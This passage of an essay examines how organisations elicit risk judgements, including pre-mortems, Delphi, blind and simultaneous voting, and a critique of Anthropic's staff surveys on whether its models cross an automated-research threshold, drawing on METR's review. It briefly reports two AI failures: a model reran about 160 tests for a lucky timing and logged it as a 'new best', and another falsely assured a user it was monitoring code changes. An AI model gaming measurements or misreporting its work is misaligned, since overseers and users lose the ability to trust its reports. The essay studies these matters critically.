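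Anonymity is less of a problem when a concern has an owner, because the security lead can measure the response time to an alert without knowing who raised the concern. For each of the other five groups of causes, the executive approving the launch writes down why the company is accepting the risk. The whole team receives these reasons and the results of the checks, so the anonymous authors find out what happened to their concerns.

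### When nobody owns the list or the date is fixed

If no one is assigned to follow up, 12 people can leave the room thinking that someone else will deal with the alerts. In Klein's article, the project manager reviews the list, but the manager may be the person most attached to the plan. The National Weather Service's handout adds some follow-through by telling teams to address the two or three greatest concerns, hold another meeting about the rest, and look at the list again every three or four months. That schedule may suit a long project, but in the internal-access example, the first review could come after the imagined incident.

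A list that nobody is responsible for acting on could even leave a team worse off. In the flu experiment, Veinott and colleagues also asked students for solutions. Confidence then rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem, although nobody had carried out a solution. A team could likewise feel reassured by good ideas that it never acts on.

Giving each item an owner doesn't help much if the launch date can't move. If proper monitoring would take six weeks to build and the launch is in three, the owner can only look for something quicker. In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman guesses that a pre-mortem on a plan that is about to be adopted will generally lead to changes but won't cause anyone to abandon it. He means this as praise, since the changes take little effort and everyone can see that they help. But failing to stop a plan is a serious weakness if the model shouldn't have such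 broad access at all.

People also adjust what they write if they know a delay has been ruled out. The National Weather Service handout warns that organisations often analyse problems while subtly signalling that nobody should find a "showstopper". A pre-mortem can be run the same way. Klein co-wrote a paper on how Wall Street firms misuse the method, according to Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*.

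Companies can move launch dates, however. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room* reports that Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days because its testers still weren't sure it was safe. An internal launch should be easier to delay because no customers are waiting, and the company could start by giving one team's agents read-only access while the owners finish their checks. An executive who has already ruled out a delay should say so before people start writing, so they can spend the hour deciding which systems to keep the model out of on the first day.

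## Blind risk ratings and secret votes

After the pre-mortem in the internal-access example, the team still has to estimate how likely it is that nobody will respond to an alert in time. If the executive who wants the launch gives an estimate first, the others may settle near it. A company can prevent this by asking for blind ratings, which people write down before they see anyone else's.

Companies often combine blind ratings with anonymity and a discussion afterwards, but they can use any of these without the others.

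### What independence, anonymity and discussion each correct

Rating independently stops people from copying one another. An engineer who hears three senior colleagues say "low" may say "low" too, perhaps reasonably assuming they know something. The company then counts four independent opinions when it has only three. People can prevent this without anonymity by writing their ratings on signed cards and turning them over at the same time.

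Anonymity protects an engineer who believes the risk is high but doesn't want executives to know they think so. But if unsigned ratings appear on a screen one at a time, later raters can still copy earlier ones.

Discussion lets raters learn relevant facts from each other. An engineer who knows that the biology test gave the model only a few minutes per task can move the average slightly by rating the risk higher, but telling the others about the time limit might change all of their ratings.

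### How much are 16 opinions worth?

Averaging ratings helps because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose *n* people each give a rating with variance *s*², a measure of how widely ratings scatter, and any two people's ratings have correlation *r*. The value of *r* is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if everyone's errors always match.

The variance of the sum of the ratings has two parts. Each of the *n* people contributes *s*², and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of people contributes *rs*². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides its variance by *n*², which gives

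variance of the average = *s*²(1/*n* + *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*)

With 16 raters and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average rating is *s*²(0.0625 + 0.28125), or about 0.344*s*². The average of *n* independent ratings would have a variance of *s*²/*n*, so the company learns about as much from its 16 raters as it would from 1/0.344, or about 2.9, independent ones.

| Correlation between raters | Independent raters that 16 are worth | Most that any number of raters can be worth |
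|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between raters' errors is 0.3, asking a thousand people is hardly better than asking 16. Lowering the correlation helps much more, and blinding removes the part that comes from copying. Some correlation will remain because colleagues read the same draft and learned the same methods. Adding a few raters from another team or an outside evaluator may therefore help more than adding many from the same team.

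The formula covers only scatter, so it leaves out any error that all raters share. Suppose the true chance of a serious incident is 30%, but all 16 raters are biased ten percentage points low because they trust the same weak test. Their ratings also scatter with a standard deviation of 12 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the typical (root-mean-square) error of their average is √(10² + 12² × 0.344), or 12.2 points. If blinding cuts the correlation to 0.1, the error falls only to 11.1 points, and even the average of infinitely many independent raters with the same bias would be ten points too low.

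Shared errors can be much larger than that. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Before they saw one another's answers, the geometric mean of their guesses was 338 kilometres, while the true length is 734 kilometres. The geometric mean suits such lopsided guesses better than the ordinary average.

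### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, is the best-known procedure that combines independence, anonymity and an exchange of reasons. In an early application, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut a country's munitions output by a set amount. The ratio of their highest estimate to their lowest fell from about 100 at first to about three by the final round.

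Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, explains the steps using a forecast of the world's population in 2000:

1. Each expert makes an estimate alone and rates their own competence on the question. The organisers calculate the median and the range that covers the middle half of the estimates.
2. The experts see these figures, revise their estimates if they wish, and give their reasons.
3. They see the new figures and a summary of the reasons for high and low estimates, and explain which arguments they find unconvincing.
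4. They see the counter-arguments and make a final estimate. The median of these is the group's answer.

In the Delphi method, the experts never meet or learn who wrote what. Dalkey (1969) writes in *The Delphi Method* that anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people and controlled feedback keeps out irrelevant talk. Taking the median of the experts' answers eases the pressure to conform, since each opinion counts even if it differs from the group's.

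The details of the procedure can bring back some of the pressure to conform. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which people whose estimates fall outside the middle half are invited to defend or reconsider them. That may bring out a fact the others have missed. But it also gives the lone engineer who rated a risk "high" extra work that nobody in the majority has to do, and the easiest way to avoid it is to move towards the middle. Asking everyone for reasons in the first round would be fairer.

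Early tests gave mixed results. In a small RAND experiment in 1964, staff answered almanac questions over several rounds. Brown reports that those who received feedback agreed more closely than a control group that didn't, but were no more accurate. Dalkey later ran a larger set of experiments with students. In one comparison, groups using questionnaires were more accurate on 13 questions and face-to-face groups on seven, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all the experiments, anonymous feedback improved the group's answer more often than not. Dalkey also found that the groups' errors were larger than random scatter around the truth would produce, which suggests their members shared a bias.

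*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the studies up to that time. In 12 studies, Delphi groups beat "statistical" groups, which combine members' separate estimates; they lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. But there was no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured procedures. A count of wins doesn't show how large the gains were, and Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original method in important ways, such as how expert the panel is and what feedback it receives. These results give a company good reason to use some structured procedure for its ratings, but not much reason to insist on four rounds of questionnaires.

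Running several rounds also takes time, and *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that participants may drop out. A variant called real-time Delphi has no fixed rounds, and *BARD* (2020) explains that participants see other people's contributions and amend their own whenever they like. That would suit a developer with a release date a few days away. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) gives up anonymity between the experts, who meet and try to agree on a judgement. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out that groups using such methods sometimes fail to agree.

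In the simplest variant, people rate the risk privately, discuss it openly, then rate it privately again, and the organisers combine the final ratings. A team can do this in an hour. Whether a team should use this method depends on how learning what the others think affects people's judgement.

### Does it help to see other people's estimates?

Lorenz and colleagues tested this with almost no social pressure. Students in groups of 12 sat in separate cubicles and answered each of six factual questions five times. Between rounds, they saw nothing for some questions, the group's average for others, and everyone's estimates for the rest. They earned money for being close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

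When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. As the estimates converged, the truth more often lay near the edge of their range, so the range would have misled an outsider who used it as a guide.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to explain this:

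error of the average = average individual error − diversity

Individual error, diversity and the error of the average guess are all squared distances. If the truth is 25 and two people guess 10 and 30, their individual errors are 225 and 25, which average 125. Each guess is 10 away from their average of 20, so diversity is 100, and the error of the average is 25. If they then compare notes and both say 20, the average individual error falls from 125 to 25, but the average guess is still 20. The company's estimate is no more accurate, and the company can no longer see that the two people disagreed.

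Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that the combined error fell slightly when students saw the average, possibly because of a quirk of the experiment's questions. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, raise the more basic objection that the students exchanged numbers but not reasons. In their own experiment, students estimated alone, discussed each question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and estimated again. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone didn't improve on any.

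However, these scores measure individuals, who can improve while their average stays the same. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) reanalyzed the same data in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* and found that discussion brought the group average closer to the truth in 55% of cases, which is not clearly better than chance.

Becker and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to ask whether discussion helps in general, because the answer depends on people's initial estimates. Suppose four people put the chance of an incident at 10%, a fifth puts it at 60%, and the truth is 25%. Their average is 20%, which is a little low. If one person dominates the discussion, the average will move towards that person's view. Any of the first four would pull it down, away from the truth, and only the fifth would pull it up. So if the dominant person is no better informed than the rest, discussion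 has an 80% chance of making the average worse.

They tested the idea on 4,000 people in groups of 20. When most members' first estimates were on the same side of the average as the truth, discussion improved the average in 69% of groups. When most were on the wrong side, discussion improved it in only 40%. Groups did better when their most talkative member started on the right side, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else. Groups that exchanged only numbers were much less affected by where their first estimates fell, though they also showed no clear improvement overall.

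A risk team can't know in advance which side of its average the truth lies on, but it can hold more than one discussion and stop any one person from dominating, for instance by giving everyone a turn to speak. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, then answered alone again. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. When people answered undiscussed questions a second time, the crowd's average improved by less than 3%, so simply thinking again doesn't explain the gain. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three AI models also became more accurate by deliberating.

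Navajas's groups were independent of one another, so a mistake in one didn't spread to the rest. Sixteen raters could do the same by splitting into four groups of four that don't talk to each other until all the groups have finished. But Navajas's participants were mostly answering questions like how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and no one's boss was in the group. The method might work less well when the question has no known answer and some members of a group work for others.

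### Facts that only one person knows

Blind ratings can be unanimous even when the raters would change them if they pooled what they knew. Suppose five people rate a model's risk. They all know the same three reassuring facts, and each knows one worrying fact that the others don't. Each person weighs three reassuring facts against one worrying one and writes "low". Together they know five worrying facts and only three reassuring ones, but nobody could tell that from five identical ratings.

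Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the experiment in 1985. They divided information about several candidates for student president among the members of student groups, then asked each group to choose the best candidate. According to *Group decision making*, a set of course notes, groups rarely chose the best candidate when each member's share of the information favoured an inferior one, even though the members together had all the information they needed.

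Discussion fails partly because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up than facts that only one person knows. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all five members of a group has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. People also enter the discussion with a preference, and they become surer of it when they hear others repeat the facts behind it.

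In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, in which some facts are known to only one member of a group. These groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They decided better when they brought up more of the facts that only one member held. Talking through computers instead of in person made no difference, so a developer can't solve the problem by moving the meeting online.

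In these experiments, a correct answer exists and the researchers have deliberately hidden it, so groups in ordinary life probably fail less often. But specialists at an AI developer do know different things. One has read the logs, another has tried the model by hand, and a third knows what the outside evaluator said. The company could ask each of them to submit a rating and any facts they think the others may not know, then circulate a list of these facts before anyone speaks.

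The company could keep the risk ratings anonymous and ask people to sign only the facts behind them, since those facts would reveal who wrote them anyway. Saying that the model had four minutes per task is less risky for an employee than saying that the executive's launch is too dangerous.

### Anonymous comments in electronic meetings

Since the 1980s, researchers have studied meetings in which people type comments into shared software that can show or hide their names. These studies are the most direct test of whether anonymity itself improves a group's decisions, because researchers can keep the rest of the meeting the same.

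In *Social Processes and Group Decision Making*, a meta-analysis of such experiments published in 2000, Tom Postmes and Martin Lea found that anonymity had only one reliable effect. People contributed more, especially more criticism, but they did not reliably make better decisions.

More criticism is useful to a company that worries about employees staying silent. Many participants in laboratory experiments on meetings have little to fear from one another, so anonymity might do more for an engineer whose manager is in the room. But more criticism doesn't necessarily lead a group to better decisions.

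### When the FDA's advisers stopped voting in turn

The best evidence from real decisions comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult applications for new drugs and medical devices. Until mid-2007, members voted in turn, each giving their name, their vote and an explanation before the chair called on the next. From August 1, 2007, all members were to vote at once, normally by pressing electronic buttons. After the chair announces the result, each member says how they voted and why.

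Members therefore cast their votes in secret, and the votes become public a few minutes later. The change made votes more independent, but members still have to answer for how they vote because their votes are not anonymous.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how often members had followed earlier voters against their own judgement. They concluded that about half the members were willing to do so if the earlier votes went the other way, and that members actually did so in 9% of the votes cast in turn. Temporary members were more prone to it than regular ones. These figures depend on a statistical model of how experts vote, because nobody can observe a member's private opinion. If they are right, most votes were sincere, but a committee of 11 would have had about one member who voted against their own judgement to follow the others.

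*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined 1,091 votes at 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of the votes were unanimous before the change, compared with 26% afterwards. The estimated fall was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%, after adjusting for differences in the products, questions and committees.

The discussions before the vote also covered a wider range of subjects, and members shared the speaking time more equally and put more of their questions to one another. The study's explanation is that members who vote in turn can keep quiet during the discussion and learn what their colleagues think from the early votes. When everyone votes at once, they have to ask beforehand. Statistically, the broader discussions accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. If that explanation is correct, the FDA set out to stop members from copying one another and also got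 them to share more of what they knew, which groups with hidden profiles fail to do.

Fewer unanimous votes don't necessarily mean better advice, so the study also followed 215 drugs that the committees had recommended and the FDA had approved.

| What happened to the drug later | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
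| Given the FDA's strongest warning, having been approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Given a stronger version of that warning, having been approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees didn't achieve this by recommending fewer drugs. They recommended 67% of those they considered before the change and 72% after it. But drugs approved later have had less time for problems to emerge, and when the study adjusted for this, only the fall in new warnings was statistically clear. Every committee changed its procedure on the same date, so there was no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. The results held up when the study compared only the three years on either side of the change, which makes a slow trend a less likely explanation for the broader discussions, but the link to safer drugs is weaker.

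OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could adopt the same procedure before it makes a recommendation. It would take a few minutes, and the chief executive could still question each member about their reasons. However, the FDA's advisers don't work for the FDA. Employees of an AI developer who know that the chief executive will soon hear how they voted may vote with that in mind, and voting simultaneously doesn't prevent this.

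It also comes too late to undo the influence of the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined non-unanimous votes by one FDA device panel between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later because of where they sat were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. Perhaps the early speakers had already persuaded most of the other members. A company could check for this by taking blind ratings before and after the discussion, then asking the people who changed their minds what had persuaded them.

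## Anthropic's staff surveys on whether a model crosses a threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees how close its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was to a dangerous threshold. Five gave answers suggesting that the model might be close to the threshold or had already reached it. The company questioned only those five about their answers, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model had reached the threshold.

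### Why Anthropic asked its staff

A model would reach Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had used small research tasks to show that earlier models fell short, but this worked only while models failed tasks that such a researcher could do. A model that passed them might still be unable to replace the researcher, because the job also involves running a vaguely defined project for a week and judging which work matters most.

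Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It scored 0.61 on one set of tasks, and Anthropic felt able to rule the threshold out only if the score was below 0.60. On another task it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model used an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. With the standard scaffold, its best result was 190 times faster. Anthropic therefore had to judge both what the model could already do and what it might do with better tools, which is hard to test before those tools exist.

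Anthropic asked members of its technical staff for their opinion and wrote that its conclusion rested primarily on their answers. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time it also included people from general research and infrastructure, though it acknowledged that someone who has hardly used a model can't judge it well.

### Five answers that changed

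Anthropic asked staff whether, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Several of these five had given answers that seemed inconsistent. For example, someone might have said that the model could replace a junior researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company then gave the result as 0 out of 16.

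Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic mentions that some respondents felt Opus 4.6 would already be close to the threshold if it had powerful enough scaffolding. That is consistent with the figure of zero if such scaffolding was more than three months away, but anyone who saw only the zero would think the staff were more confident than they were.

Even with the survey results, Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also used a stricter level of security and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, the two precautions that crossing the threshold would have required. A few more yeses might therefore have changed little about the release, which gave the company less reason to steer the answers. But later that month, Anthropic also cited the survey in a Risk Report as evidence that the risk of catastrophe from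 automated research was "very low".

### What METR found

METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's Risk Report and published its findings in May. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

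One of METR's more serious objections was that the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered every probability below 50%. If all 16 respondents thought there was a 2% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, the result would be 0 out of 16. It would also be 0 out of 16 if 12 people put the chance at 5% and four put it at 45%, for an average of 15%, but a company should be much more worried in that case. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

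METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. In an earlier trial, it found that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that newer models do speed developers up, but that its trials probably understate the gain because some developers declined to take part or withheld some of their work. Since researchers have trouble measuring the effect even in a controlled trial, employees are unlikely to estimate it accurately from memory. METR was especially sceptical of employees' guesses about what a model they hadn't used for long could do with better scaffolding. Some of the use they were judging also involved earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

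METR considered other problems minor, including the small number of respondents, the decision to follow up only on answers that implied more risk, and the wording. Anthropic had told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" the stricter safety level. The most important question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee who was unsure could easily take that as a hint about the expected answer.

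METR then found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. The person may well have thought the answer was no, but as METR's summary put it, the company had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer directly.

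METR saw no reason to think that the conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original Risk Report.

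METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, a word the Risk Report had left out. METR published a second version of its review that assumed both changes. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, though it had the right to veto publication. METR hopes to limit that right in future to redacting sensitive information.

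### Correcting a mistake or pressing for an answer

Anthropic had good reason to contact the five, because people do misread survey questions and these answers contradicted others the same people had given. If the company had published the five yeses without checking, some might have come from people who had misread the question.

But some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may have misread the question too. Suppose that four of 16 employees think a model could replace a junior researcher and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misunderstands the question and gives the opposite answer. Three of the 12 sceptics then say yes and one of the four others says no, so the company sees six yeses. If it talks only to those six and clears up every misunderstanding, it ends up with three yeses instead of the correct four, which it would get by talking to all 16.

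Following up only with staff who answered yes gives a more accurate result here than not following up at all. But it can only lower the number of yeses, even if everyone is honest. A company that uses this method to show that a model is safe will therefore tend to err in its own favor.

Pressure could lower the count further, even if nobody intended it. Someone who gets a direct message about their answer, when their colleagues don't, may guess that the answer was unwelcome. They can avoid more questions by saying they misread the survey question instead of defending their answer. The sender's identity would matter because the survey's main purpose was to inform the Responsible Scaling Officer's decision, and an employee may find it harder to disagree with someone who works for that executive. Anthropic's account doesn't identify the sender.

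Neither Anthropic nor METR states whether the respondents were anonymous to the people who analysed the survey. Somebody knew whom to message, so the answers were at best confidential, not fully anonymous. Full anonymity with no way to contact the five would have protected them from pressure, but it would also have prevented Anthropic from finding out whether they had misunderstood. A survey tool that passes messages without revealing names, as a two-way hotline does, would have let the company ask.

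### How little 16 answers can prove

Even if all 16 people had understood the question and said no, the company would have learned fairly little about what the rest of its staff thought. Suppose Anthropic had chosen them at random, and let *p* be the share of all its technical staff who would say yes. The chance that one randomly chosen person says no is 1 − *p*. If the staff is large, the chance that all 16 say no is

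(1 − *p*)¹⁶

To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with 16 noes, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

At 95% confidence, up to 17% of the technical staff might have said yes. That limit is higher if the company counts the answers differently.

| Way of counting | Yeses | Upper limit for all technical staff |
|---|---|---|
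| Anthropic's reported result | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Person who never answered directly counted as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Everyone's first answer | 5 of 16 | 55% |

These limits probably make the survey look more informative than it is, because Anthropic didn't choose people at random. It picked them to cover different kinds of work, which is sensible with so few respondents but means that nobody can calculate how well they represent the staff. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 randomly chosen people who all say no, and bringing it below 1% would take 299.

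The calculation also concerns only what employees believe. The company could survey every employee and still be wrong about the model if they all said no because they had tried it with the same poor tools.

### Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it announced in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. This time the company published the first answers without following up, though it suspected that a follow-up would have lowered the numbers, as one did for Opus 4.6.

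METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections two weeks earlier, though nothing shows that this led the company to change its approach. Publishing the unedited answers was an improvement, since readers could see the disagreement and judge Anthropic's guess for themselves. But the guess had little support, because five earlier respondents changing their minds doesn't show that five different people would change theirs about a stronger model.

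The two models also drew similar shares of worrying first answers, about 31% of respondents for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic described the newer model as a striking leap in capability. Samples this small could easily miss a large rise in the share of worried staff. Alternatively, misunderstandings may have produced most of the worrying answers both times, in which case the surveys measured how confusing the question was more than how capable the models were.

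By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model would now cross it if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole staff, so the old survey question could still help rule out the first possibility, but it was less useful for ruling out the second. METR had objected that AI could greatly speed up research by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose the direction, and an employee could honestly say that such a model wasn't a replacement for anyone.

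For Mythos Preview, the survey was only supporting evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how their research was going. The company conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, so it published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model had finished speeding up some code but ran about 160 more tests, many of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded one unusually fast result as a "new best".

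Such examples are easier to check than an executive's impression, and an employee who thinks they are unrepresentative can point to others. But Anthropic chose them to illustrate weaknesses. A list of a junior researcher's worst mistakes would also look bad without showing that the researcher couldn't do the job.

In May, Anthropic didn't survey its staff about Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model was less capable than Mythos Preview, so the earlier conclusion still applied. That is reasonable if the conclusion about Mythos Preview was correct. The company again relied mostly on everyday use, and gave five examples of failures that staff had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. In one session, the model kept assuring a user that it was monitoring code changes when nothing was.

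The August Risk Report again cited staff opinion. According to Zvi, many engineers were starting to say that AI might be able to replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic still judged that its models couldn't replace its whole research staff and hadn't yet doubled the pace of progress. Because the threshold was now harder to reach, engineers could give the answer that had mattered most in February without changing the company's conclusion.

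The August report also introduced CoBench, a test that measures how often a model can find the cause of problems Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably handle. Anthropic's best internal model, Model 2, found the cause in 62.8% of cases, while the company thought a model able to replace its researchers would manage about 85%. Nobody can lower a test score by persuading a colleague in a direct message, and readers can compare scores from one report to the next. However, someone at Anthropic still had to choose the 85% threshold, and a blind survey would be a good way to find out whether colleagues agree with it.

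### A better survey

Suppose Anthropic surveys its staff on whether a new model crosses a threshold. It could randomly choose 60 people from those who have used the model for at least 20 hours. That would exclude people who know too little to judge, without limiting the survey to enthusiasts. If all 60 said no, Anthropic could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the staff with that much experience would say yes.

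The survey would have a neutral title and describe the job concretely. For instance, respondents might estimate the chance that the model could take a one-paragraph brief, work for a week with only the help a new employee would get, and produce acceptable research. Each respondent would give two percentages, one for the model with today's tools and one for three months later, and explain in a sentence what they assumed about those tools. They would do this before seeing anyone else's answers, as in the first round of the Delphi method. A separate question would cover how much the model was speeding up the company's research, since that could be a concern even if the model couldn't replace anyone.

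Then comes the follow-up. A computer would randomly assign 30 of the 60 to a ten-minute conversation with someone who has no part in the decision, such as an outside evaluator. The interviewer would ask everyone the same questions, starting with what they took the survey to mean, and would pass on their revised percentages without their names. The other 30 would simply reread the definition on their own and answer again. (Garbling the answers wouldn't work here, because the interviews would reveal which of them were real.)

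Comparing the two groups would show whether the conversations were changing people's answers. Suppose the average estimate starts at 20% in both groups, then falls to 15% among people who only reread the definition and to 3% among those who had a conversation. The first drop might occur because some people had misread the question. The conversations would seem to account for the other 12 percentage points, and the company should find out whether the interviewer gave people useful information or made them feel they should lower their estimates. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about five points, so a gap of less than ten could easily be chance.

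Anthropic couldn't learn much by splitting only 16 respondents into two groups. It would do better to have the outside interviewer talk to all of them.

Anthropic would publish the full range of percentages from both rounds and the number of people who didn't answer. A reader could then see that five people had changed their minds, and by how much. The company should also decide beforehand which result would stop it from ruling the threshold out. For Opus 4.6 it set no such limit and said only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" for a model that had crossed the threshold. It could commit to treating a model as having crossed if, say, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 20% or more. Any such number is partly arbitrary, but nobody could adjust it after seeing the answers.

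None of this would make employees better at judging AI, which was one of METR's main doubts. Anthropic could test their judgment by adding ten real week-long projects to the survey, asking people to predict which ones the model would complete, and then having the model try them. If the staff expected it to complete two and it completed seven, the company would have good reason to think their other estimates were also too low. The surveys and conversations would take about 15 hours of staff time in total, but the projects would take much longer, so the company would need to start them well before the model's planned release.

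## Answering for a judgement, and dissent under one's own name

When Anthropic contacted the five employees whose survey answers suggested danger, it was asking them to justify judgements they had already made. Having to give reasons can make people think harder, but it can also make them defend their position more stubbornly or guess what the questioner wants to hear. The effect depends largely on when people learn they will have to explain themselves, and to whom.

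### When having to give reasons helps

Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, cares how people reach their conclusions and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" have this effect.

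An earlier experiment shows what happens when some of the conditions are missing. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised one group complete anonymity and asked everyone else to sign their names and expect a recorded conversation in which they would justify their opinions to another participant. They told some of those who signed that this person was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and the rest nothing about the person's views.

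About half the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the rest afterwards. Coders then rated the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of the death penalty would score 1, and someone torn between punishing terrible crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person would score 3.

| Whom participants expected to face | Complexity if they wrote their thoughts first | Complexity if they marked their opinions first |
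|---|---|---|
| Nobody (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to face a stranger thought in more complex ways, but only if they had not yet committed to an opinion. Those who had already recorded their opinions thought in simpler terms than the anonymous group, apparently because they were gathering arguments for their own side.

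When participants knew the audience's views, they instead reported opinions closer to those views. On a seven-point scale where higher means more liberal, the anonymous participants who wrote their thoughts first averaged 4.80, compared with 5.49 for those expecting a liberal and 4.37 for those expecting a conservative. The shift shrank when Tetlock and colleagues accounted for the thoughts people had written privately. So some participants seem to have persuaded themselves of the other person's view, and would probably have said they believed it.

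An important limit of the experiment is that complex thoughts can be wrong, and nobody can score an opinion on the death penalty for accuracy. Still, it suggests that an AI developer should tell risk raters at the start that they will have to explain their ratings, and should have them explain to someone whose view they can't guess. An outside evaluator might be suitable, but a chief executive who has already announced a launch date would not be.

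Experienced professionals may be just as sensitive to their audience. In a simulated meeting with real advertising staff, *Do the Right Thing* (1999) found that accountability could lead them to stress information their main constituencies would find acceptable instead of the most accurate information. How people are asked to explain their views may matter too. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) contrast asking people to "justify/defend" their views with asking them to "help us to understand" those views, but say that researchers have not yet fully investigated such signals.

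### Answering for the method or for the result

Under process accountability, people have to show that they reached a judgement properly, whatever happens afterwards. Under outcome accountability, they answer only for whether they were right. An evaluator accountable for process would have to defend the time limit in the biology test, while one accountable for outcomes would be judged on whether the model later turned out to be dangerous.

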